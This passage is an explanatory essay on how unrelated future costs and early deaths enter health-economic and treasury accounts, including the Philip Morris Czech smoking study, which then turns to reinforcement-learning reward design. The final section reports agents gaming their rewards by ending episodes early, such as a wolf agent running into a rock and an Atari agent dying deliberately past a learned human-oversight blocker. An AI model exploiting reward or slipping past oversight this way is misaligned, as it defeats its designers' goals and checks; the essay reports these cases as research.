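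The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organization that assesses the value of drugs, does the opposite of NICE and includes unrelated costs in its main result. It recommends a second analysis without them if a treatment would not be cost-effective even at a price of zero. Its readers and NICE's committees may therefore see similar pairs of figures, but with a different one as the standard result.

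Including unrelated costs would cause a different problem in assessments that do not use QALYs. When Kearns wrote his report, NICE assessed some medical devices by comparing costs and listing health effects separately. If those assessments had counted the cost of survivors' later care, a device that saved lives would have looked more expensive, with no QALYs to offset the cost, so its manufacturer would have had an incentive not to show that it saved lives.

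### How much the ratios change

The practical case for exclusion in England weakened soon after Kearns reported that no British equivalent of the Dutch tool existed. Perry-Duxbury, Asaria and colleagues (2020), in *Cured Today, Ill Tomorrow*, built one from average NHS spending by age and sex, with an adjustment for the higher cost of the last year of life. They combined these costs with survival curves from published studies of three treatments that NICE had recommended. The results below also remove the cost of related diseases:

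| Treatment | Age at start | ICER without unrelated costs | ICER with unrelated costs | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osimertinib, for lung cancer | 62 | £42,956 | £47,225 | 10% |
| Midostaurin, for leukaemia | 48 | £38,033 | £40,594 | 7% |
| Heart valve replacement by catheter | 80 | £16,905 | £22,308 | 32% |

The paper's abstract gives an increase of 7% to 13%, but this range fits only the two cancer drugs. The increase for the valve procedure reaches 39% if the analysis accounts for diabetes, which is common among these patients. That percentage is high partly because the procedure's original ratio was low. In pounds, the three increases range from £2,561 to £5,403 per QALY.

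The valve patients also show why the timing of costs matters. Adjusting for the last year of life cut the increase in their ratio by a quarter, from £7,171 to £5,403. Without the adjustment, the analysis would have treated some of the cost of dying as an extra cost of living longer.

Age makes a large difference. Perry-Duxbury and colleagues also imagined rescuing someone from a fatal accident at no cost, so that the only expense was the person's later medical care. Rescuing a newborn cost £1,300 per QALY, and rescuing an 80-year-old cost about £8,000. A newborn will use much more care over a lifetime but will also gain many more healthy years, and discounting shrinks costs that are decades away. These estimates leave out long-term care, such as nursing homes, and including it would probably widen the gap.

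The ICER for the Dutch heart failure drug rose more, by just over half. Analysts calculated it under both rules because, as de Vries and colleagues report, the Netherlands changed its guidelines while the manufacturer's application was under way.

A comparison of five countries suggests that no single percentage could correct for the missing costs. Mokri, Kvamme and colleagues (2022), in *Future medical and non-medical costs and their impact on the cost-effectiveness*, estimated what later costs would add to the ICER of a treatment that prevents a death. Using the British discount rate of 3.5% for every country, they found the following amounts, in euros per QALY:

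| Country | Medical costs, death prevented at 25 | Medical costs, death prevented at 75 | Non-medical costs, death prevented at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 5,200 | 22,200 | 12,600 |
| Germany | 3,600 | 14,500 | 17,800 |
| United Kingdom | 3,200 | 10,100 | 15,200 |
| Spain | 2,300 | 4,900 | 15,700 |
| Greece | 500 | 1,000 | 9,600 |

Some of the difference between countries comes from what they record. The Greek medical figures cover only hospital inpatients, while the Dutch ones include long-term care. Greek families also pay for much of their own healthcare and look after many elderly relatives themselves, neither of which appears in the public accounts. An analyst could follow a rule to count all medical costs and still miss most of them because nobody recorded them.

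Mokri and colleagues then applied their estimates to a later study of the same heart failure drug. For Dutch patients aged 65, counting both medical and non-medical costs raised the ICER from €19,200 to about €43,000 per QALY. The drug's effect on patients was the same in both calculations. Neither the Dutch rule nor NICE's requires counting all of these costs.

### Rising costs and a fixed threshold

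Even the related costs that NICE already counts can make life-extending drugs look worse over time. Large, Trim and colleagues (2026) modelled this effect for the Office of Health Economics, a London research organization, in *The impact of inflation on incremental costs in HTA* (health technology assessment, the kind of appraisal that NICE carries out). Pfizer commissioned and funded the work, and employs three of the six authors.

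The researchers modelled hypothetical drugs for breast cancer, lung cancer and lymphoma, basing the patients and their care on recent NICE appraisals. They assumed each drug halved the rates of cancer progression and death, and set its price so that the ICER was about £25,000 per QALY for a launch in 2000. They then kept the price and health effects the same and moved the launch later, one year at a time, using actual NHS costs to 2024 and assuming 3.84% annual inflation after that.

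By 2030, the ICER had risen by 30% for the lung cancer drug, 32% for the breast cancer drug and 45% for the lymphoma drug. Patients who lived longer needed more months of scans, clinic visits and other care, and each month cost more than it had in 2000. When the researchers changed the breast cancer drug so that it delayed the disease without extending life, its ICER fell by 3%. This supports their explanation that the added months of care cause the increase.

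The model shows that a threshold fixed in pounds gradually becomes harder for life-extending drugs to meet, but not how high the threshold should be. Large and colleagues argue that it would have had to rise by at least 30% to 45% to keep supporting the same drug prices. But if the threshold represents what the NHS gives up elsewhere, it should follow the cost of producing health with other treatments. Inflation probably raises that cost too, though according to the report, researchers have not separated its effect from other influences. A higher threshold would also let companies such as Pfizer charge more. In April 2026, NICE raised the top of its normal range by 17%, to £35,000, but the modelled lymphoma drug would exceed that by 2030, at £35,901.

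### Whose treatment becomes too expensive?

Counting every later cost would make treatment harder to justify for people who already need a lot of care. Sarah Davis, a health economist at the University of Sheffield, made this objection in *Should cost effectiveness analyses for NICE always consider future unrelated medical costs?*, a BMJ debate with van Baal, Morton and colleagues (2017). She accepted that an analyst who wanted only to produce as much health as possible from a fixed budget should count all medical costs, but argued that a health service also has to distribute care fairly.

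NICE counts social care costs along with NHS costs. Davis gave the example of flu vaccination for disabled people who need expensive social care. If a vaccine keeps such a person alive, the public will go on paying for their care with money that might have produced more health elsewhere. Davis argued that society would never accept this as a reason to withhold the vaccine, and that withholding it would face legal challenges under British equality law. She also thought it unfair to give new patients dialysis, despite its poor value, while refusing existing dialysis patients a drug that would let them live longer on it. In such cases, she wanted committees to consider results that leave out the unrelated costs.

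The objection also applies to older people, as both Kearns and de Vries and colleagues recognize. Each extra year of an older person's life usually brings higher medical costs and, because health declines with age, fewer QALYs. Poorer people could also lose. Kearns cites a study of people over 55 in Kent which found that care cost over £400 more per person in the most deprived fifth of areas than in the least deprived. If analysts used separate costs for rich and poor areas, saving a life in a poor area would look like worse value. National averages would hide that difference, but care in poor areas would still cost more.

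Van Baal and colleagues replied that leaving the costs out harms the other patients who share the fixed budget. They wrote that pretending the costs do not exist amounts to "deeming the lives of some future patients worthless".

Suppose the NHS gives drug A free of charge to 100 patients who each need £30,000 a year of other care. They gain 150 QALYs, and their care costs £6 million. At £35,000 per QALY, that money would produce 171 QALYs for other patients. Treating the 100 patients therefore loses a net 21 QALYs, whether or not the analysis includes the £6 million. Davis could reasonably answer that fairness to people who depend on dialysis justifies losing 21 QALYs. Her argument is a good reason not to apply the threshold mechanically, but a committee needs to know how many QALYs would be lost before it can decide whether fairness justifies the loss.

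De Vries and colleagues suggest that decision makers could count all the costs and use a higher threshold for some patients. The Netherlands already varies its threshold from €20,000 to €80,000 per QALY, depending on the share of remaining health that patients would lose to their illness. For drug A, even a threshold of £40,000 would leave nothing to pay for the drug, because the NHS already spends that much per QALY on these patients' other care. To buy the drug at £30,000, the NHS would have to accept £60,000 per QALY for this group and explain why it would not pay as much for others.

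## Studies finding that early deaths save the state money

A survivor costs a health service money only through later care. A finance ministry also pays the survivor's pension and collects less tax from people once they retire. A death soon after retirement can therefore look like a saving in the ministry's accounts, and several studies of smoking have reported such savings. A tobacco company paid for the best-known study and later apologized for it.

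### The Czech accounts for 1999

In 2000, the Czech branch of Philip Morris hired a consulting firm to find out whether smokers were a burden on public finances, as the country's health ministry had said. Arthur D. Little's *Public Finance Balance of Smoking in the Czech Republic* (2000) covered the state and municipal budgets and the public health insurers for a single year, 1999. The balance came to 5,815 million koruna in the state's favour, or about $150 million:

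| Entry | Million koruna |
|---|---|
| Excise tax on tobacco | +15,648 |
| Value-added tax (VAT) | +3,521 |
| Tax on tobacco companies' profits | +747 |
| Customs duty | +354 |
| Health care saved by early deaths | +968 |
| Pensions saved by early deaths | +196 |
| Housing for the elderly saved by early deaths | +28 |
| Treating smokers' illnesses | −11,422 |
| Treating illnesses from second-hand smoke | −1,142 |
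| Sickness benefits | −1,667 |
| Income tax lost through early deaths | −1,367 |
| Fires | −49 |
| **Balance** | **+5,815** |

Taxes supplied 94% of the income. Early deaths saved 1,193 million koruna, and the consultants pointed out that the balance would still have been +4,622 million without those savings.

Some of their method was careful. People who gave up cigarettes would spend the money on something else and pay VAT on that, so the consultants counted only 3,521 million of the 6,135 million koruna of VAT on tobacco. To estimate the cost of treating smokers, they multiplied the cost of each disease by the share of cases that smoking causes:

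share = P × (RR − 1) ÷ (P × (RR − 1) + 1)

P is the proportion of people who smoke, and RR is a smoker's risk of the disease divided by a non-smoker's. If 30% of men smoke and smoking triples the risk, smoking causes 0.6 ÷ 1.6 = 37.5% of cases. No Czech figures for RR existed, so the consultants used American ones.

According to the table, early deaths saved the state 1,193 million koruna but cost it 1,367 million in income tax, a net loss of 174 million.

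The pension entry is probably a mistake, however. Arthur D. Little assumed 22,000 deaths from smoking, 33% of them before pension age. That leaves 14,740 pensioners, who each lost 3.1 years of life on average. The state paid 6,143 koruna a month for each pensioner, including health insurance, so one year of payments to all of them would have cost

14,740 × 6,143 × 12 = 1,087 million koruna

That is more than five times the 196 million printed for the whole 3.1 years. The totals for housing and lost income tax are each about 2.2 times one year's amount, after discounting at 6.75% a year. The pension total is about 2.2 times one month's amount, which suggests that somebody mistook the monthly payment for a yearly one. The corrected pension saving would be about 2,360 million koruna, so the consultants seem to have greatly understated the saving that caused the controversy. With the correction,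 early deaths would have left the state almost 2,000 million better off after lost income tax, and the balance would have been close to 8,000 million.

### The reaction

The study caused an outcry in July 2001. CNNfn's *Morris study blasted* (2001) quoted Matthew Myers, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, who called the company "a wolf in sheep's clothing". A Philip Morris spokesman replied that the study dealt only with economic effects in one year and did not suggest that smoking benefited society. The company later stopped defending the study and, according to NPR's *Death Saves You Money*, said, "we sincerely regret this extraordinarily unfortunate incident". NPR also reports that campaigners tried to undermine the findings while using them against the industry.

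*The net effect of smoking on healthcare and welfare costs* (Tiihonen, Ronkainen and colleagues, 2012) quotes the Czech prime minister, Miloš Zeman, as saying that he supported the budget by smoking, since smokers pay tobacco tax and die before the state has to look after them in old age.

The consultants had warned that nobody could conclude from their results whether smoking was good or bad for the individual or for society. They treated the loss of quality of life as outside the study's scope, and they left out 19 deaths in fires because their effect on public finance was too small to matter.

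### What American smokers cost other people

Economists who were not working for a tobacco company had asked a similar question in the United States. Manning, Keeler and Newhouse (1989) estimated the discounted lifetime costs that smokers and drinkers impose on everyone else. They counted more than a treasury would, including group life insurance and other schemes whose members share the costs, along with fires, road accidents and the courts. They found that non-smokers subsidized smokers' medical care and life insurance, while smokers subsidized non-smokers' pensions and nursing homes.

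*External Costs of Poor Health* (2007), a set of University of Notre Dame lecture slides, reports that, in 1986 dollars, each pack of cigarettes cost other people 16 cents, while smokers paid 37 cents in tax on it. Counting all deaths from fires and second-hand smoke as costs to others raises the figure to about 38 cents, roughly the same as the tax.

Manning and colleagues concluded that smokers probably paid their way but that drinkers did not. Much of the difference arises because the accounts include people killed by drunk drivers but leave out smokers' own deaths, which make up most of the deaths from smoking. According to the slides, most of the cost of heavy drinking comes from the drunk-driving deaths, valued at $5 million each.

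Economists make this omission because they want to know what tax would make smokers pay for the harm they do to others, and they assume that smokers have already weighed the harm to themselves. The evidence for that assumption is mixed. In one survey cited in the slides, smokers overestimated the risk of lung cancer, saying that 37 in 100 smokers would get it because of smoking when the true figure was 5 to 10. But they may underestimate addiction. In a survey of high-school smokers, 56% expected to have stopped within five years, but only 31% did.

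Viscusi (1994), in *Cigarette Taxation and the Social Consequences of Smoking*, updated the accounts and adjusted them for the falling tar content of cigarettes. The table shows his estimates of what each pack cost other people, in cents, at three discount rates. A minus sign means a saving. These figures assume that a smoker's risk depends on average tar levels over the previous 20 years:

| | 0% | 3% | 5% |
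|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 60 | 46 | 41 |
| Sick leave, life insurance and fires | 22 | 14 | 11 |
| Lost taxes on earnings | 72 | 33 | 10 |
| Nursing homes | −52 | −20 | −7 |
| Retirement pensions | −242 | −100 | −31 |
| **Total, before rounding** | **−140** | **−27** | **25** |

Pension savings dominate the total unless the discount rate is high. They come late in life, so raising the rate from 3% to 5% cuts them by more than two-thirds and turns a net saving into a net cost. Even that cost was below the average cigarette tax of about 53 cents a pack. Viscusi wrote that, taken at face value, his results at 3% implied that smoking "should be subsidized rather than taxed".

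But the totals also depend on which other costs are counted. Viscusi estimated deaths from second-hand smoke separately, because he thought the evidence was weak, and concluded that taxes still exceeded the cost to others. Evans, Ringel and Stech calculated that smoking by pregnant women, which such accounts usually leave out, costs 42 to 72 cents a pack, which alone would outweigh the 27-cent saving. A Congressional Research Service study republished by Tax Notes put the net cost to others at about 33 cents a pack in 1995 prices. Its lower estimate was a net saving, mainly because smokers leave pensions unclaimed.

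All these sums are far smaller than what smokers themselves lose. Viscusi and Hersch later estimated the cost to smokers of their higher risk of death at $222 a pack for men and $94 for women, in 2006 dollars and at a 3% discount rate. The estimate falls below $25 at discount rates of 15% or more, but even a few dollars a pack would exceed every total in the table.

### Do smokers cost more in health care over a lifetime?

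Shorter lives almost automatically save the state money on pensions. It is less clear that smoking also saves it money on health care, because smokers need more care while they are alive.

Barendregt, Bonneux and van der Maas (1997), in *The health care costs of smoking*, used Dutch life tables, which show how many people survive to each age. They compared a mixed population with one of only smokers and one of only non-smokers. At some ages, smokers' care cost up to 40% more than non-smokers'. But if nobody smoked, total costs would be 7% higher for men and 4% higher for women than in the mixed population, because more people would live to the ages when care costs most.

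Barendregt and colleagues modelled the effect on health spending if every smoker quit. Spending would fall at first, but after 15 years it would be higher than if nobody had quit. They noted that someone who discounted the later costs, or stopped counting early enough, could still report a saving.

*The costs and benefits of smoking to the Australian economy* (Scollo and Greenhalgh, 2019) summarizes the case against such findings. Critics say that the models underestimate how much more smokers cost each year, since the true gap exceeds 100% at its peak. They also argue that analysts should discount future costs at 3% to 5%, which gives less weight to the costs of people who become ill later. They find that smokers have higher lifetime costs at these rates. In 2016, the US National Cancer Institute and the World Health Organization reached the same conclusion for high-income countries.

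Discounting isn't always necessary to get that result. In an English model by Godfrey and colleagues, described in *Making the economic case for prevention*, 1,000 male smokers cost £8.6 million more over their lifetimes than 1,000 non-smokers. Discounting at 3.5% reduced the difference to £4.1 million. In *Development and application of an economic model (EQUIPTMOD)*, smokers who quit within a year have lower discounted costs than those who don't in all five countries studied. In England, the costs are £9,602 for quitters and £14,563 for the others.

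Some studies avoid the issue by leaving out the health care that quitters use in the extra years they live. *The health, financial and distributional consequences of increases in the tobacco excise*, a study of Lebanon, does this explicitly, citing earlier evidence that quitting saves money in the long run anyway. This makes the savings easier to calculate, but the resulting estimate can't help show whether the earlier evidence is right.

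Smokers in rich countries probably have higher discounted lifetime health costs than nonsmokers, although without discounting their costs could be higher or lower. If so, the argument that early death saves the state money depends mainly on pensions.

### Finnish men, followed for 27 years

Most of this research relies on models, but Tiihonen and colleagues followed 1,976 men in eastern Finland, who were 54 to 60 when they joined the study in the 1980s. By the end of 2010, 71% of the 493 smokers had died, compared with 37% of the non-smokers. The researchers used life tables to predict when the remaining men would die, and estimated that smokers lived 8.6 years less on average, or 9.2 years less after adjusting for birth year.

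A living smoker's hospital care cost about €1,600 more a year. Over the whole study, however, the average smoker cost €4,720 less because he died sooner. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.59), and the data left out visits to family doctors and medicines taken at home. Pensions mattered far more. Without discounting anything, the researchers found these gains to public finances per smoker:

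€4,720 (health care) + €48,110 (tobacco tax) + €126,850 (pensions) = €179,680

They then subtracted €11,660 of income tax that smokers did not pay because they retired earlier, and €34,230 of tax on the pensions they did not receive. This left the state with a gain of about €133,800 per smoker.

Unlike the Czech consultants, Tiihonen and colleagues also put a price on the lost years. They valued a QALY at €30,000 and gave the years a quality weight of 0.74, so that each one was worth €22,200. The loss came to €203,960 per smoker:

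€133,790 − €203,960 = −€70,170

The result changed sign although nothing about the men's lives, taxes or pensions had changed. The reversal does not depend on a particularly high price for a QALY, since the savings and the value of the lost QALYs are equal when each QALY is priced at about €19,700. Smokers in the study were poorer and less educated than non-smokers. Adjusting for some differences between the groups, including education and blood pressure, gave a loss of €71,600 (95% confidence interval €52,300 to €90,800).

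### How drug A becomes a £70,000 loss

The invented drug A, at £30,000 for two more years of life and £8,000 a year of other medical care, shows what produces results like these. Suppose that the patient also draws a state pension of £12,000 a year. The treasury's accounts then show a loss of

£30,000 + (2 × £8,000) + (2 × £12,000) = £70,000

Even with a free drug, the treasury would lose £40,000.

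The treasury's accounts have no entry for years of life, so the benefit of the drug is missing. The patient gains 1.5 QALYs, worth £52,500 at £35,000 each. The accounts also include the pension when the treasury pays it but not when the patient receives it. Pensions are transfers, so in society's accounts the £24,000 cancels out. With both corrections, the drug produces a gain:

(1.5 × £35,000) − £30,000 − £16,000 = £6,500

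Neither correction is enough by itself:

| | Pension counted as a cost | Pension treated as a transfer |
|---|---|---|
| **Years of life left out** | −£70,000 | −£46,000 |
| **Years of life counted** | −£17,500 | +£6,500 |

The Finnish study made only one of the two corrections. It put a monetary value on the lost years of life but still counted taxes and pensions only from the state's side. If those transfers cancel out, society saves €4,720 per smoker on health care but loses years of life valued at €203,960. The net loss is about €199,000 per smoker, nearly three times the published figure. Smokers also lost €34,370 in earnings by retiring early, which would increase the loss further.

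In the Czech accounts, transfers alone are enough to reverse the result. Scollo and Greenhalgh object that tobacco tax is itself a transfer and not a benefit to the country. Without the taxes, pensions and sickness benefits, only health care, housing and fires remain:

968 + 28 − 11,422 − 1,142 − 49 = −11,617 million koruna

The gain of 5,815 million has become a loss twice as large, even without putting a value on the years of life lost. The consultants assumed that the average smoker loses 5.23 years, so 22,000 deaths also meant about 115,000 lost years.

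The years lost to early death can dominate the total once analysts put a monetary value on them. Scollo and Greenhalgh cite an estimate that smoking cost Australia A$136.9 billion in 2015–16, of which A$117.7 billion was for lost life, pain and suffering. The estimate included A$2.3 billion in savings on health care that smokers died too early to need, but this made little difference to the total.

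### What pensions buy

Cancelling out the pension leaves out one real cost, the food and heating the patient buys with it. If drug A's patient spends the whole £24,000, other people have £24,000 less to consume. Under Meltzer's rule, society's accounts should include the patient's consumption.

Analysts who count the patient's food and heating as costs must also count their benefit to the patient. Otherwise the pension is counted again as the cost of what it buys, and the £6,500 gain becomes a £17,500 loss again. If the food and heating are worth exactly what they cost, the gain stays at £6,500, and if they are worth more, it is larger.

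The same rule applies to taxes within a treasury's own accounts. When American states sued tobacco companies in the 1990s, they counted the medical costs of smoking but not the savings from early death. The Cato Institute's *Cash Crop, Cash Cow* objected that a complete assessment should include the nursing-home care and pensions that smokers who die early never receive. It added that anyone who counts unpaid pensions as a saving must also count the payroll taxes they never pay. The states' accounts were one-sided in the opposite direction from the Czech prime minister's and made smoking look more expensive to the state than it was.

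### When the treasury stands in for society

A treasury's arithmetic is correct when it records drug A as a £70,000 loss, but the loss doesn't show whether the drug is worth having. Arthur D. Little warned its readers not to treat such figures as if they did. Tiihonen and colleagues were less careful about the distinction. They set out to measure the economic effect of smoking on society, but their main measure was each man's contribution to public finances.

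*Smoking and the Public Purse* (2017), published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, calculated that without smoking the British government would spend an extra £9.8 billion a year on pensions, health care and other benefits, after allowing for the extra taxes people would pay. The paper added £9.5 billion of tobacco duty, subtracted £4.6 billion of costs from smoking, and estimated the government's net gain at £14.7 billion a year.

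The Institute of Economic Affairs also estimated that smoking caused 96,045 deaths in 2015 and shortened each of those lives by 13.3 years. With those years discounted at the same 3% as the money, the government gained about £14,000 for each year lost. NICE would normally pay at least £18,750 for a year of life at a quality weight of 0.75, so the gain is less than the state is willing to pay for life elsewhere, even before the duty cancels out.

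If a government's literal objective were to maximize the treasury's balance, it would do best if people paid tax throughout their working lives and died on the day they retired. Similarly, a learning system that loses reward at every step can do best by ending its episode early. No finance ministry aims for early deaths, because ministers answer to voters and the law forbids killing pensioners, but neither of these limits is part of the accounts.

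### What a budget study can answer

Governments still need to know what longer lives will cost them. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of proposed laws for Congress, studied this in 2012 by modelling a 50-cent-a-pack rise in the federal cigarette tax. *Analysis of the Budgetary Impact of Policies That Could Improve People's Health* (Baumgardner, Bilheimer and colleagues, 2013) summarizes the results. With the higher tax, almost 1.4 million fewer adults would smoke by 2021, and about 10,000 of those non-smokers would otherwise have died. By 2085, over 3 million fewer would smoke, and 200,000 of those non-smokers would otherwise have died earlier.

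To separate the effects of smoking from those of poverty or education, the CBO compared smokers with non-smokers who otherwise resembled them. *Presentation on Raising the Excise Tax on Cigarettes* (Baumgardner, 2014) reports that smoking reduced earnings by 4% to 7%, depending on age. The CBO reported the later effects over time, mostly as a share of national income, instead of discounting them all into one total, so readers can see when the budget gains and loses.

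Through 2021, revenue would rise by about $41 billion, nearly $38 billion of it from the tax itself and most of the rest from healthier people earning more. Spending would fall by less than $1 billion. Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, would spend less in the first decade but more later, because people who would otherwise have died would still be alive. Better health would reduce the deficit for about fifty years and then increase it, always by less than 0.01% of national income. Revenue from the tobacco tax increase would be larger than these effects throughout the 75 years.

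The CBO studied a change in policy, so its answer is more useful to a finance minister than the Czech balance, which Arthur D. Little calculated by comparing the Czech Republic with an imaginary country where nobody smoked. That comparison does not show that discouraging smoking would lose money, because a government can discourage smoking by raising the tax. According to the Notre Dame slides, a 10% rise in price reduces cigarette consumption by about 4%, so a higher tax can increase revenue and save lives.

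Budget studies can also test claims about who pays for whom. The Czech health ministry had said that smoking cost the state more than it brought in, and accounts limited to public finances were a reasonable way to check. Accounts like those of Manning and colleagues can show whether a tobacco tax covers the costs smokers impose on others, but neither kind of account can show whether a country is better off when its smokers die early. Baumgardner and colleagues say that lawmakers would probably also consider health, deaths and the proper role of government, and that these were beyond the scope of the CBO's budget analysis.

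A forecast of higher pension costs helps governments decide how to pay them. *Targeting Tobacco*, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's commentary on the CBO study, calls longer lives "great for the country" and suggests raising the retirement age in line with life expectancy. If the ratio of working years to retirement years stayed the same, pensioners and taxpayers would share the gain. The proposal is a way to pay for the extra years, not a reason to avoid them, though it has opponents, especially among people whose jobs wear them out before 65.

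## Time limits in reward design

Suppose a learning agent has to walk to a goal 15 steps away. It loses 1 point for every step, a common way of discouraging delay, and gains 10 points when it arrives. It can also end the episode at any time, for example by walking off a ledge. Its possible totals are

Walk to the goal: 10 − (15 × 1) = −5

End the episode at once: 0

An agent that maximizes its total reward will walk off the ledge. It receives a penalty for every step and none for ending the episode, so falling stops the penalties.

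### When quitting scores higher

Let c be the cost of a step, N the number of steps to the goal, G the reward for reaching it and q the score for quitting now. Walking beats quitting only if

G − cN > q, which means N < (G − q) ÷ c

If the agent loses c = 1 point per step, gains G = 10 for reaching the goal and gets q = 0 for quitting, it will set off from nine steps away but not from eleven. If the designer deducted 6 points for quitting, the agent would also set off from 15 steps away, because walking would score −5 and quitting −6. From 30 steps away, it would still quit, because walking would score −20.

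The score of 0 for quitting usually comes from a convention. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and always gives a reward of 0. If every other state has a negative reward, the absorbing state is the best state to be in.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a version of this for an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment works. Death is worth 0 to this agent, so it will take an action that leads to certain death whenever it has one if no reward can be above zero, and will avoid such actions if no reward can be below zero. The paper suggests that designers could arrange the rewards so that an agent shuts itself down once it is intelligent enough to be dangerous.

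### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding the same number to every step's reward may look harmless, because no step becomes better or worse relative to another. But it can change the agent's best policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The table shows the walker's totals if an episode can last up to 100 steps:

| Added to each step | Reward per step | Quit at once | Walk straight to the goal | Wander, then reach the goal at step 100 |
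|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −5 | −90 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | −40 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | 25 | 110 |

The agent quits in the first case, walks to the goal in the second and wanders for as long as it can in the third. Adding k to every reward adds k × T to the total of a policy that lasts T steps. The gap between two policies that last T₁ and T₂ steps therefore changes by

k × (T₁ − T₂)

Adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the difference in total reward between two runs if both last equally long. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains that such a constant is harmless if every possible run from a given state has the same length, as in tasks with a fixed length and tasks that never end.

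In a task that never ends, designers usually keep the total finite with a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. The constant then adds

k + γk + γ²k + … = k ÷ (1 − γ)

to every policy's total. With k = 2 and γ = 0.99, every policy gains 200 points and their order stays the same. A policy that ended the episode after 15 steps would gain only 28.

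One remedy is to keep counting rewards after the episode ends. Suppose the walker goes on losing 1 point per step until step 100, whatever it does. Quitting then scores −100 and walking to the goal scores −90, so the agent walks. But it no longer has a reason to hurry, because arriving at step 99 also scores −90. To keep the time pressure, the designer has to stop the penalty when the agent reaches the goal but not when it quits, which means judging what each kind of ending is worth.

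The data may also not show which constant is right. Some systems learn their reward from people's choices between pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour. If the clips are equally long, adding a constant to each step's reward raises both totals by the same amount, so the choices cannot reveal the constant, even though it may determine whether the agent quits. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests adding an endless series of zero-reward steps after each ending. A clip that contains an ending then includes some steps with a known reward, so the choices can reveal the constant.

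Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that designers can add hints to a reward without changing the best policy if each hint equals the change in a "potential", a score that the designer gives to every state. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, a step toward the goal earns 1 extra point and a step away loses 1, so walking in circles earns no extra points.

Episodes that end need an extra condition. Giving every final state a potential of 0 is enough, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The walker starts at a potential of −15, so walking to the goal and quitting each earn 15 extra points. The totals become 10 for walking and 15 for quitting, and the agent still quits. If the designer forgot the condition and left the potential at −15 after quitting, only walking would earn the extra points, and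 the mistake would accidentally help by making the agent walk.

### Agents that learned to die

Agents have found such solutions in practice. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a translation of a Chinese news article, describes a game in which a wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep and lost 1 for hitting a rock and 0.1 for every second that passed. After 20,000 rounds of training, the designers found that the wolf was getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into the rock and die.

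A reward can be sensible for a skilled agent and still teach an unskilled one to quit. By the formula above, a wolf that is certain to catch a sheep should chase it for up to (10 + 1) ÷ 0.1 = 110 seconds. But a wolf that has barely begun to learn catches almost nothing. Without a catch, hitting the rock is the better choice in any game longer than 10 seconds, and a wolf that dies at once gets no practice at hunting.

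*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a trick that earlier researchers had found in the Atari game Road Runner. An agent that died at the right moment on Level 1 had to repeat part of the level. It scored more there than it could on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. The objective counted the points from the repeated part but not the lost life.

Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent these deaths. A person watched the agent play and blocked fatal moves, and a neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions. But the agent still gained reward by dying whenever the network failed to block a fatal move. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait for its enemy, the Coyote, in the top right corner of the screen, a situation that probably looked unlike anything in the network's training data. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting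 mislabelled examples and retrained the network. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight.

They also tried adding a penalty for dying to the objective, larger than the total reward the agent could earn in an episode. Deaths became much rarer but did not stop, and the agent sometimes got stuck in a policy of dying quickly despite the penalty. In another game, Pong, they traced similar relapses to the agent forgetting how bad a mistake was after avoiding it for long enough.

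### Rewards learned from demonstrations

The value assigned to the end of an episode can distort what a program learns even if nobody writes the reward by hand. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied programs that learn by imitating an expert. A network called a discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the imitator's reward depends on D. Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Since the end of the episode counted as 0 under both, the first formula favoured long episodes and the second favoured short ones, whatever the expert had done.

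To show how strong this effect was, Kostrikov and colleagues used the positive formula with an untrained discriminator that gave D = 0.5 for every action. They tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, because staying upright kept the episode going. A researcher who saw only the score might have thought the robot had learned from the expert.

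The same formula failed where speed mattered. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible, but it did not learn to do so even with 600 human demonstrations. A small example in the paper suggests why. The expert goes from one state to a second and then to the goal. If the imitator steps back once before finishing, it collects the reward for the first step twice, which raises its total from about 0.77 to 1.06 even though the backward step earns nothing.

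Kostrikov and colleagues solved the problem by marking the final state and letting the discriminator learn a reward for it, so that an ending could be good or bad depending on what the expert did. The arm then learned quickly. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that this method turns a finite task into an endless one and requires programmers to add states to the environment.

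Researchers can now test for the bias directly. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes one in which an agent can either move back and forth between two states or leave for a third, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A program biased towards ending early does well when the rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1.

### When training stops but the task does not

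An episode may also end only because the researcher needs to start another. A walking robot might train for 1,000 steps at a time, although it is meant to keep walking. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) showed that many programs treated such a cut-off as if the robot had fallen over.

The error enters through the way these programs learn. They keep an estimate v of the future reward from each state and repeatedly adjust it towards a target:

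At a real ending: target = r

Otherwise, including at a time limit: target = r + γ × v(next state)

Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step, can walk indefinitely and has a discount factor of 0.99. Its future reward is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100 points. If the time limit ends an episode while the robot is walking well, the correct target for the last step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. A program that treats the time limit as a real ending uses a target of 1. The same stride then has a target of 100 in mid-episode and 1 at the end, and a program whose input leaves out the time remaining learns a misleading average of the two.

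Pardo and colleagues used the correct target to train Hopper in 200-step episodes, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

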